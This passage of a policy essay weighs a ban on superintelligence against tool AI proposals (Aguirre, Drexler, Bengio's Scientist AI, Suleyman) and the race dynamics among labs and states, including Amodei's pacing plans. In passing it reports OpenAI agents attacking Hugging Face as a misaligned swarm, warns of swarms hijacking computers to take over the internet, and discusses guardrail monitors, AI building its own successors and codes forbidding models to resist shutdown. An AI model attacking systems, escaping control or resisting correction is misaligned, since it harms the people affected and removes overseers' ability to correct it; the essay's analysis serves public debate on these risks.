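The kind of surveillance also matters. ControlAI's draft contains some useful limits. Ministers would have to explain to Parliament every six months why their precautions for developers went no further than the risk required, and an emergency order would lapse after six months unless they justified renewing it. Inspectors could not enter private homes without some other legal power. But these limits would become harder to keep if better algorithms let people train dangerous systems on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor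 everyone's computer, and think it would be wrong even if they could. They would rather restrict the work of a few thousand researchers now than leave a later government to choose between watching every household and giving up the ban.

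## Powerful AI short of superintelligence

Banning superintelligence would mean giving up far more if AI's benefits depended on building it. Many supporters of a ban expect most of the cures, discoveries and saved labour to come instead from tool AI, which is powerful in a bounded task but lacks the generality or autonomy of superintelligence. Someone who believes this can oppose superintelligence while using, selling or developing other AI, much as the scientists who argued against mirror bacteria wanted chemists to go on making mirror molecules.

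Gebru and Torres hold a version of this view and recommend building systems for defined tasks. Anthony Aguirre, Eric Drexler, Yoshua Bengio and Mustafa Suleyman have each described an alternative in more detail, though not all of them would give up superintelligence.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre dislikes "human-level AI" as a definition of AGI because it doesn't specify which humans or which abilities. In *Keep the Future Human* he defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. According to a write-up of his interview with TWiT, a podcast network, autonomy is the ability to pursue goals independently, generality is the ability to perform across many domains, and intelligence means matching or exceeding human performance.

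Aguirre would let developers build systems that are strong in one or two of these properties, but he would ban systems that are strong in all three until someone could guarantee that they were secure. The ratings in this table are rough and are not his.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hurricane-forecasting model | Low | Low | Superhuman at one task |
| A driverless taxi | High | Low | Good at driving |
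| A chatbot from 2023 | Low | High | Uneven |
| The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face | High | High | High in computing, uneven elsewhere |

A faulty hurricane model only produces a bad forecast. A faulty driverless taxi can kill someone without being told to, but it can't write software or raise money. A chatbot can answer questions on almost any subject, but only when asked, and a person decides what to do with the answer. A system that combined high capability, autonomy and generality could decide what to do in any field and do it better than the people who might want to stop it. Aguirre expects such systems to replace people almost inevitably, even if nobody intends that.

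To give companies a financial reason to build tools, he would make developers strictly liable for harm caused by systems with all three properties, and exempt developers whose systems clearly lack at least one.

Aguirre's test is hard to apply because all three properties come in degrees and developers add autonomy gradually. He told TWiT that the AI systems of the day mostly "sit there until you ask them to do something", which was a fair description of chatbots but doesn't fit the agents of 2026. No single product release marked the change, so a regulator using the test would have to decide how many hours of unsupervised work count as high autonomy.

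### Many services instead of one agent

The idea of getting general abilities without a general agent is older. Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, developed it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) criticises the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single mind with its own goals. He expected a growing collection of services instead, each doing a particular job. Lee's *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (2021) describes a service as delivering "bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time". For example, a translation service receives a document, uses a fixed amount of computing power, returns the translation and stops.

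To explain how such services could become extremely capable, Drexler treats research and development as a set of tasks, such as proposing a design, testing it and comparing the results. As developers automate more of these tasks, new services arrive faster, including services that help make other services. Technology then improves itself in a loop, but no individual system has to rewrite its own code or have the goal of becoming more powerful. His workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), summarize the idea by saying that "comprehensive" fills the role that "general" has in "artificial general intelligence".

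Dividing AI work among separate services, each with a small job and a fixed budget, should lower the risk because such a service has little use for extra resources and no reason to keep itself running. People also choose which services to develop and can use one service to check another.

Yet Drexler did not propose stopping short of superintelligence. He called his framework "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive" and thought it described the short route to superintelligent abilities. If the AI services he described together outperformed people at essentially everything, they would resemble Bostrom's collective superintelligence, and an opponent of superintelligence might want to stop them too.

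Drexler's framework has a mixed record as a forecast. Since 2019 the leading companies have mostly trained a few very general models rather than thousands of specialized ones. But they often sell those models as bounded services, and a customer who asks a general model to translate a letter gets roughly what Drexler described. The safety argument is weaker in that case, because the limits come from how the customer uses the model, which is capable of more.

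### A scientist without goals

Bengio favors AI that is highly intelligent and general but has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with a dozen colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not act. One part would generate theories about how the world works, and another would use them to answer questions.

The system would not commit itself to its favourite theory. It would weigh the answers that all the theories give:

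chance of an answer = sum, over all theories, of (chance of the answer if the theory is true × chance that the theory is true, given the data)

Suppose two theories could explain a patient's symptoms, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. A treatment has a 90% chance of working if the first theory is right and a 20% chance if the second is. The system should then report a 69% chance of success (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2). A system trained to please its users might have learned to express more confidence than that.

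The training is meant to keep goals from developing. Companies often train agents by rewarding them for results, which can teach a system to get those results in ways nobody wanted. Bengio and his colleagues would use a training objective that doesn't depend on the system's effects on the real world. They would also limit some questions to the counterfactual case in which nobody ever sees the answer. Otherwise, a system with the goal of being right could choose predictions that make themselves come true. For example, a widely read prediction that a bank will fail can make depositors panic and cause the failure.

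Bengio and his colleagues foresee three uses for the system. Scientists could use it to speed up their research. Developers could use it as a guardrail, by having it estimate how likely an agent's next action is to cause serious harm and blocking the action if the probability is too high. The third use is helping to build superintelligent AI more safely, so this proposal doesn't rule out superintelligence either.

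In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, with about $30 million from donors to develop the Scientist AI. He told the *Guardian* that LawZero aimed first to show that the method worked, starting from freely available models, and then to persuade governments, donors or companies to pay for a much larger version. He also said that a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that he had become considerably more optimistic about a technical solution.

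An inventor's optimism is weak evidence that an invention will work, and this project is hard. Nobody can list every theory that might explain the world, as the sum above requires, so a neural network has to approximate the calculation. The mathematical guarantee applies to the exact version. LawZero would have to show by experiment, at a scale close to that of the leading agents, that a large network trained to approximate it would stay free of goals.

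### Suleyman's "humanist superintelligence"

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now runs Microsoft AI, announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft in November 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that the company's agreement with OpenAI had previously kept it from pursuing AGI itself. Suleyman's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) describes systems that solve particular problems and "tend towards the domain specific". He would not give them open-ended autonomy or try to make them better than people at every task. He hopes this would deliver almost all of AI's benefits while avoiding the most extreme risks.

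His reason for the limits is close to the control premise in the argument against building superintelligence. He argued that every company and government with a system designed to keep getting smarter would have to contain and align it forever, and he had met nobody with a reassuring account of how to do that. A more focused system, in his view, would be easier to contain. He told Albergotti (2025) in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission" and that staying in control would mean giving up some capability.

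Suleyman's main example is medical diagnosis. Microsoft's MAI-DxO solved 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, on which he says human doctors reach about 20% at most. The doctors had to work without colleagues, textbooks or search engines, which helps explain their score. But MAI-DxO is a poor example of narrow AI, because it is a specialised product that relies on a general-purpose model for its reasoning. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by Microsoft's researchers, describes how the program makes the model play the parts of a panel of doctors. It did best with OpenAI's o3.

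A system that outperformed every doctor at diagnosis would not be a superintelligence in the usual sense, since it might not be any good at law or persuasion. If Microsoft built only such systems, Suleyman would be rejecting superintelligence in that sense, even though he would still be using the word for what Microsoft built.

Microsoft's plans have since broadened. A reorganisation in March 2026 narrowed Suleyman's role to superintelligence and the most advanced models, according to the technology news site GeekWire. In a message to staff that Microsoft published in Nadella and Suleyman's *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, he called creating superintelligence his "overriding mission". He wrote that it required frontier models at scale but did not mention limiting them to particular domains.

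In June the company announced seven models. The text model, MAI-Thinking-1, handles mathematics, science and programming. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) presents it as a step towards humanist superintelligence. Suleyman called the seven models "the basic building blocks of a superintelligence", according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO*. The same day's keynote, *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), also promised agents that companies can train for their own tasks and a health model developed with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Of these, the health model is closest to what Suleyman had described in November.

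Microsoft now emphasises obedience more than narrowness. In September it published a draft code of conduct for its AI. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that the models must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways people can understand. The 37-page code is meant to guide models from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026).

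These requirements are sensible, but writing them down doesn't make a model follow them, and Suleyman himself had said that nobody knew how to guarantee control. He also pledged in December 2025 to stop development if AI began to threaten humanity, according to Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience*. Without an agreed test for when that has happened, Microsoft would have to judge its own AI while its competitors kept developing theirs.

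On this evidence, humanist superintelligence is more a cautious way of building superintelligence than a refusal to build it. A person who wants superintelligence banned could, without contradiction, welcome the Mayo Clinic model and oppose the rest of the programme.

### Hurricanes and proteins

Whether people can have almost all the benefits without superintelligence depends partly on how much generality matters. Two results from 2026 support somewhat different conclusions.

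Google DeepMind has a model that only forecasts hurricanes. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, which gives people about an extra day to prepare. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the US National Hurricane Center ranks the model among its best tools. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry compared it with the center's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well. It can do this without understanding chemistry or holding a conversation, and forecasters still decide what to tell the public.

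Weather forecasting is unusually well suited to specialised AI, though. Researchers have decades of measurements to train on, the question hardly changes from one storm to the next, and within days everyone knows whether a forecast was right. Few problems in education or mental health have these advantages. The hurricane model is good evidence that specialised AI can be extremely useful, but much weaker evidence that it can do most of what people want from AI.

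Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, and biologists have used purpose-built models to design new proteins that attach to a chosen target. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general-purpose models could design such proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. Specialised models still helped by supplying sequences and choosing among the candidates.

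About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). AlphaProteo, a specialised system that Google DeepMind announced in 2024, had success rates between 9% and 88% on seven targets. The targets were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and OpenAI's result doesn't show that general models have overtaken specialised ones. But OpenAI did get a useful result from a general-purpose model. Such generality most helps people with unusual problems, for which no company would train a specialised model.

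So a rule that allowed only narrow systems would probably lose something valuable. But GPT-6 is not a superintelligence, and a ban on only more capable systems would still allow the protein designs. A strict limit on training, such as the one in Scher and colleagues' treaty, would sacrifice more, since nobody could train a successor as large. The two results are little evidence about benefits that only a superintelligence could provide, because none exists to compare with.

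How much people should be willing to lose depends on the risk. Let *V* be the value of everything people would have without more advanced AI, and *B* the extra benefit of a superintelligence that went well. Safer AI can deliver a share *s* of that benefit, and building superintelligence carries a risk *p* of extinction. Stopping short is then worth *V* + *sB*, while building is worth (1 − *p*) × (*V* + *B*) on average. Stopping short is better when

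(1 − *p* − *s*) × *B* < *p* × *V*

If the risk is 10% and safer AI delivers 90% of the benefit, the left side is zero, so stopping short is better however large *B* is. If safer AI delivers only half the benefit at the same risk, stopping short is better only when *B* is less than a quarter of *V*. Someone who expects superintelligence to add centuries to people's lives would put *B* far above a quarter of *V*.

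How close "almost all the benefits" comes to all of them therefore matters a great deal to the moderate version of the argument against building superintelligence. It hardly matters to Yudkowsky and Soares, who put *p* close to one. The formula also assumes that safer AI carries no risk of extinction and that people never build superintelligence later. The case for stopping short is weaker if safer AI does carry some risk, and stronger if people can build superintelligence later, because they would then get the remaining benefits after a delay.

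### Tools that become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued that AI tools that only give advice would lose out to agents that can act on their own. A tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it, so a business that uses agents will be faster and cheaper than one that uses tools. Agents may also become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which experiments to run and what to learn from next.

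The market has largely gone his way. GeekWire described Microsoft's reorganisation as a response to the shift from chatbots to agents that act. In announcing the reorganisation, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote of AI that carries out multi-step tasks, though he wanted users to keep clear points of control.

But a customer who wants an agent doesn't necessarily want one that can do everything. Albergotti thinks Microsoft's customers would be happy with average intelligence and superhuman reliability. A bookkeeping agent needs some autonomy but no knowledge of virology. Aguirre's proposal would allow such an agent if its makers really limited its range of abilities.

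Companies may not want to give up general models, since starting from one is often the easiest way to make a narrow system. They are therefore unlikely to hold back for long by themselves, but governments may still be able to make them. Governments got rid of leaded petrol even though drivers and oil companies liked it because it was cheap and worked well. Suleyman concedes that less safe systems may develop faster and that preventing this will take coordination between companies and governments.

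People can also assemble agents out of tools. A short program can prompt a language model for the next step towards a goal, carry it out, feed back the result and repeat. Drexler never denied this. In a passage quoted on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, he treats agents as "a class of service-providing products", but not as what drives progress. A regulator can respond by applying Aguirre's test to the assembled system rather than to each part. That would work reasonably well for a company running thousands of agents in a data centre, but not for someone at home with a downloaded model, unless downloadable models are too weak for the resulting system to matter.

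Bengio's Scientist AI has a version of this problem. Someone could ask it what a brilliant fraudster would write to a particular bank manager, send the message, type in the reply and ask what the fraudster would write next. The predictor has no goals of its own, but together with the person it acts as a very capable fraudster. If a program asks the questions, the fraud can continue without the person.

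One reply is that the Scientist AI can act as its own guardrail by estimating whether an answer would lead to harm and withholding it if so. That should stop many ordinary users, but not someone who has stolen the system and removed the check. Another reply is that the user supplies the goal in this case, so the danger is misuse rather than misalignment. That is true of the fraudster, but less clearly true if someone asks the system to predict what a superintelligent agent would recommend, because an accurate prediction of a deceptive agent's advice is itself deceptive advice.

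### Harm without an agent

People can misuse AI that is neither autonomous nor general. In *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, Alexander (2019) thought that AI services might be safer and easier to control than agents, but worried about malicious people using them.

Even a narrow AI tool can identify potential chemical weapons. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) describes an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company with a model that proposed new drugs and avoided toxic ones. Its researchers changed the model to favor toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that it scored as likely to be highly toxic, including VX, one of the deadliest known nerve agents.

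Someone with a list of toxic molecules still has to make the substance before using it as a weapon, which gives suppliers and police a chance to notice. The culprit is also a human being who usually wants to go on living, and the threat of prison may deter them. None of this would help against a misaligned superintelligence. General systems can also help with poisons, as well as with much else, so the possibility of misuse is no reason to prefer them to narrow ones.

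Stopping short of superintelligence would not remove every extinction risk from AI. A specialised biology model that helped someone design a working mirror ribosome would bring the creation of mirror bacteria closer. Neither a ban on superintelligence nor Aguirre's rule against combining the three properties would stop anyone from building such a model. For tools like this, governments would need rules specific to the field, such as the limits they already place on gain-of-function research, and checks on who orders the materials.

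## Warning of extinction while building

Several leaders of the companies closest to building superintelligence have warned that it could kill everyone, and these leaders are among the people who could most easily stop short of building it. On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI each published a plea for limits on AI. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) read these pleas as an admission that the companies trust neither themselves nor each other in an unregulated race. Both companies are still building, which many critics call hypocrisy, but the builders have an argument for continuing.

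### The builders' argument

Most versions rest on four premises:

1. Someone will build superintelligence, whatever any one company does.
2. A careful builder is better than a careless one.
3. A company has to be at the frontier to influence how others build.
4. A company that refuses alone gives up the benefits without removing the risk.

Therefore, a careful company should build, and warn people while it does so.

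Amodei (2026) gives the fullest defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He argues that refusing to build either deprives people of such benefits or leaves AI to authoritarian governments.

That "or" matters because two of the premises conflict. If someone else will build superintelligence anyway, a company that refuses to build it loses profits and influence, but humanity doesn't lose the cures. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether the company's influence makes the world safer.

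In November, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* how he thinks the influence works. He argues that the risk from AI depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, and rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. A company that does this work well can start what he calls a race to the top. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

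Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman make a similar case in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and argue that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Demis Hassabis, now chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Burnham's government had refused to back a ban on superintelligence.

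### Two preferences that are easy to confuse

Wanting nobody to build superintelligence is different from wanting not to build it oneself. A company could sincerely want nobody to build it and still build it because its rivals will, just as a fishing crew may want a quota that binds every boat but keep fishing while there is none. A researcher might also refuse to work on superintelligence without wanting to forbid anyone else from doing so.

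A small example shows how the two preferences can differ. Developers A and B each decide whether to build. If neither builds, the outcome is worth 100 to each. Extinction is worth 0. A developer who builds alone can take its time, so the risk of extinction is 20%. If both build, they hurry, and the risk is 40%. Surviving as the winner is worth 110, while surviving under the rival's superintelligence is worth 50. If they race, each has an even chance of winning, so surviving is worth 80 on average.

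Multiplying each value by the chance of survival gives these results:

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 100, B 100 | A 40, B 88 |
| **A builds** | A 88, B 40 | A 48, B 48 |

Both developers like the top left cell best. A should hold back if it expects B to hold back, because 100 is better than 88, but it should build if it expects B to build, because 48 is better than 40. The developers may therefore end up in a race that neither wants.

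If A thinks the chance that B builds is *q*, holding back is worth 100 − 60*q* to A and building is worth 88 − 40*q*, so building is better once *q* exceeds 60%. Even a false warning that a rival is racing can therefore start a race.

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the term "prisoner's dilemma", but in that game each side does better by building whether or not the other does. The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if winning is worth 150 instead of 110, since building alone is then worth 120. In an assurance game, an agreement may only need inspectors who can show each side that the other has stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, it also needs penalties, because each side would gain by cheating on a rival that has stopped.

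### When building first brings no prize

The prize in the table is based on the assumption that the winner usually controls what it has built. Suppose instead that Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly right, so that building without a rival carries a 90% risk of extinction and a race carries 95%.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 100, B 100 | A 5, B 11 |
| **A builds** | A 11, B 5 | A 4, B 4 |

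Now A should hold back whatever B does, so "someone else will build it" is no longer a reason to build. If B builds, A is very likely to die either way, but building too makes A's survival slightly less likely.

This can happen even when the risk is well below 90%. In the original example, holding back while B builds is worth 40 to A. Racing is worth 80 multiplied by the chance of survival, so it is the worse choice if the race raises the risk above 50%. The choice depends on how much danger the second builder adds, compared with how bad it would be to lose.

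A person who cares mainly about human survival should be even more reluctant to join. By joining B, A raises its own result from 40 to 48 but cuts humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 60%. A builder who justifies joining on these figures is accepting a higher risk of extinction to avoid living under a rival. That can be reasonable if the rival is a brutal dictatorship, but it is odd for somebody who fears extinction above all.

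Amodei would reject the assumption that a second builder adds danger, because he believes Anthropic has made the whole industry safer than it would otherwise have been. If he is right, joining is better for everyone, and the builders' argument is strong.

Rival governments may also disagree about the risk. A government convinced that nobody can control superintelligence has no reason to build it, but has a strong motive to stop a rival that thinks control is easy and goes ahead.

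### The United States and China

American officials and executives often describe AI as a race with China. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States might lose such a race, that the race might provoke a war, and that both countries might lose control of what they build. Older arms races also carried the risks of defeat and war, but the risk of losing control is new, because superintelligence might end up ruling over the country that built it as well as its rival.

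They also conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States would make a serious mistake by racing. If the chance that China builds is 30%, then with the original figures, holding back is worth 82 to the United States and building is worth 76. But officials who wrongly put the chance at 80% would build, and China, seeing this, would have good reason to build too. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve safety, both alone and with China, and to avoid provoking a race.

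Defenders of racing can reply that intentions change, and that China might sprint as soon as it saw an opening. That worry is fair, and it is a good reason to watch Chinese data centres closely, but it is a weaker reason to race before there is any sign that China is sprinting.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of the three authors, had argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing isn't in any country's interest. They think it greatly increases the risk of catastrophe and leaves safety researchers too little time. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. Some analysts whom Rendall and colleagues cite share that doubt, some because countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence, others because spies would soon erase the winner's advantage.

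In the original example, if surviving as the loser were worth 70 instead of 50, with the same risks, holding back while the rival builds would be worth 56 and racing only 54, so there would no longer be any reason to race. Much of the case for racing therefore depends on the belief that second place would be a disaster. That belief is easier to defend for a sudden leap to superintelligence than for gradual progress, in which the loser would have time to catch up.

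Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety proposed deterrence instead in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A country that saw a rival trying to gain dominance through AI would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, possibly with strikes on data centres. Knowing this, neither side would try, because the threat removes the prize shown in the table for building alone.

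The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas this threat is to stop a project before it succeeds. The saboteur therefore has to know when to act. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but they can't show whether a data centre is training a superintelligence or a better chatbot. A country might strike too late, or panic, strike a harmless project and start a war with a nuclear power. Sabotage also only delays development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that carefully designed deterrence might help, but they put more weight on cooperation. Deterrence seems most useful as a backstop for an agreement, since inspectors could provide evidence where a saboteur would otherwise have to guess.

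Amodei would seek agreements with China while keeping American controls on chip exports, and he welcomed a hotline that the two governments set up in September 2026 for reporting AI incidents. He also thinks that democracies could slow down without losing their lead. Export controls give democracies time to slow down, but they may also persuade Chinese leaders that the Americans want them to lose, which would make cooperation harder.

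### Why Amodei changed his mind

In January 2026 Amodei described the dangers of AI at length in an essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, but ended it with "We have no time to lose". This dismayed Häggström, who saw Amodei as pressing ahead at full speed without asking for the public's consent. By September Amodei was asking the industry to slow down.

He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Nobody was hurt, but he thought that a more capable swarm, just as misaligned, could do catastrophic damage. He warned that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked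 computers. He asked every leading company to behave as if the incident had been its own.

His remedy is pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
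2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some such agreements would be legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with due attention to how hard it is to verify compliance.

Pacing, as Amodei describes it, means that companies keep building more capable models but take enough time to make each one safe. He writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He says even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

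Amodei did not support the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023, and he still thinks it made little sense. He questioned what anyone would have done with the time, because models of that period could not deceive people or attack computers to any significant extent. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong. Bostrom's advice to hurry towards AGI and then slow down rests on similar reasoning.

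This is a good point about laboratory research, but people could also have used the time to write treaties, train inspectors and begin tracking chips while there were far fewer of them. Amodei names public deliberation as a benefit of slowing down now, and the public could have deliberated in 2023 too. A six-month pause would probably have been too short to achieve much of this, but that is an objection to its length rather than to starting early.

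### The employees' letter and the November plan

Amodei's plan took its name from "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, including Amodei's. By early August the letter had 1,324 signatories (Willison, 2026), including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and started a company called Safe Superintelligence.

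Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". This is a smaller request than asking for a slowdown, so OpenAI could welcome the letter without changing its plans. In its statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, OpenAI predicted that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

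Six weeks later, Amodei published an essay asking companies to slow down now. Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI companies took nine hours to endorse a slower pace. They signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but no new law had followed by the end of November.

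Amodei then outlined one, under which companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside them. The government could block a model's training or release. The most novel rule is a speed limit. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. The aim is to prevent AI systems from repeatedly building their own successors without anyone understanding the process.

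Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment. It also put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety work by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to pressure from investors and rivals on the company, which had sold shares to the public that month. The training delay was still useful, because staff who moved to security work found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in Anthropic's internal systems.

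Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that if AI needs six more generations to escape control, waiting 14 days at each generation would delay that by 84 days. He compared Amodei to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

By the same calculation, six waits of 60 to 90 days under the proposed law would total 360 to 540 days, about the extra year that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Both totals are probably too high, since a company could keep making progress with its older models while it waited. But they show how far Anthropic's own commitment falls short of what its chief executive considers useful.

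| Proposal | What it asks for | Who backed it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary | More than 1,300 employees, including Amodei; OpenAI offered to help |
| Amodei's essay, September | Evaluators inside companies, then limits among democracies, then global coordination | Altman, Hassabis and Musk, in general terms |
| Amodei's legislative plan, November | A law with audits, waiting periods and power to block training | Few people outside Anthropic so far |

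The last entry is based on *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, in which Terry (2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's plan outside Anthropic. On the day the plan appeared, Altman and Hassabis each supported some limits, but not the ones Amodei proposed.

### Sacks and regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were asking for rules that they could afford and start-ups could not. He wrote that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would cripple the many small firms that adapt models for particular customers. In September he had told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they liked but to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI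 to slow down*). He preferred product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause.

Sacks is right that fixed costs fall hardest on small firms, and a law could meet his objection by exempting them. Safety advocates would want a narrow exemption, because people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards. His objection applies poorly to the speed limit, because a start-up without a frontier model would not have to wait and the leading companies would bear nearly all the burden.

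Other parts of the plan also don't look like capture. A company trying to protect itself would normally want one mild federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and companies to remain liable even if they complied with the law. Amodei agrees with Sacks that liability is useful but denies that it is enough, and he is plainly right about extinction, since nobody would be left to sue.

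Other critics want more regulation than Sacks does. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. He objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei seems to accept at least part of this, since he has written that only a law can ensure that everyone complies. A self-interested proposal can still be good, so it should be judged by the rules it contains. But legislators should get someone other than the leading companies to draft those rules.

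### Has a careful builder slowed the race?

So far, the main visible effect of companies founded to build AI carefully has been to increase the number of companies building it. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google, which owned DeepMind, to develop AGI safely. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, promising to be more careful. Each new company hired researchers, raised money and gave the others another competitor.

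Some evidence also supports the builders. Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race started anyway. This supports the premise that someone will build, at least for chatbots, which several companies already knew how to make. More recently, Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators before a White House accord recommended similar steps to the whole industry. That looks like a race to the top, although the accord is voluntary.

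Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and that a company can have some influence without leading. Both concessions weaken the premise that influence requires being at the frontier. Mowshowitz is harsher, concluding that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that the top is still "woefully inadequate".

Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, but one can calculate how much it would have to reduce the risk to offset any speedup it causes. Suppose safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If a careful company causes superintelligence to arrive a year sooner, researchers lose a year of work, and a risk that would have fallen from 20% to 18% stays at 20%. To break even, the company must cut the risk by at least a tenth through its own care and its example. If superintelligence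 arrives two years sooner, the company must cut the risk by about a fifth. A company at the front of the field might manage that, but it can't assume it will.

How much safer a careful builder is than a careless one also depends on how much care can achieve. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger wrote in September that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, one built carefully may be nearly as dangerous as one built carelessly. Care helps much more with today's models, for which ordinary safeguards often work.

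### Would the builders accept a ban?

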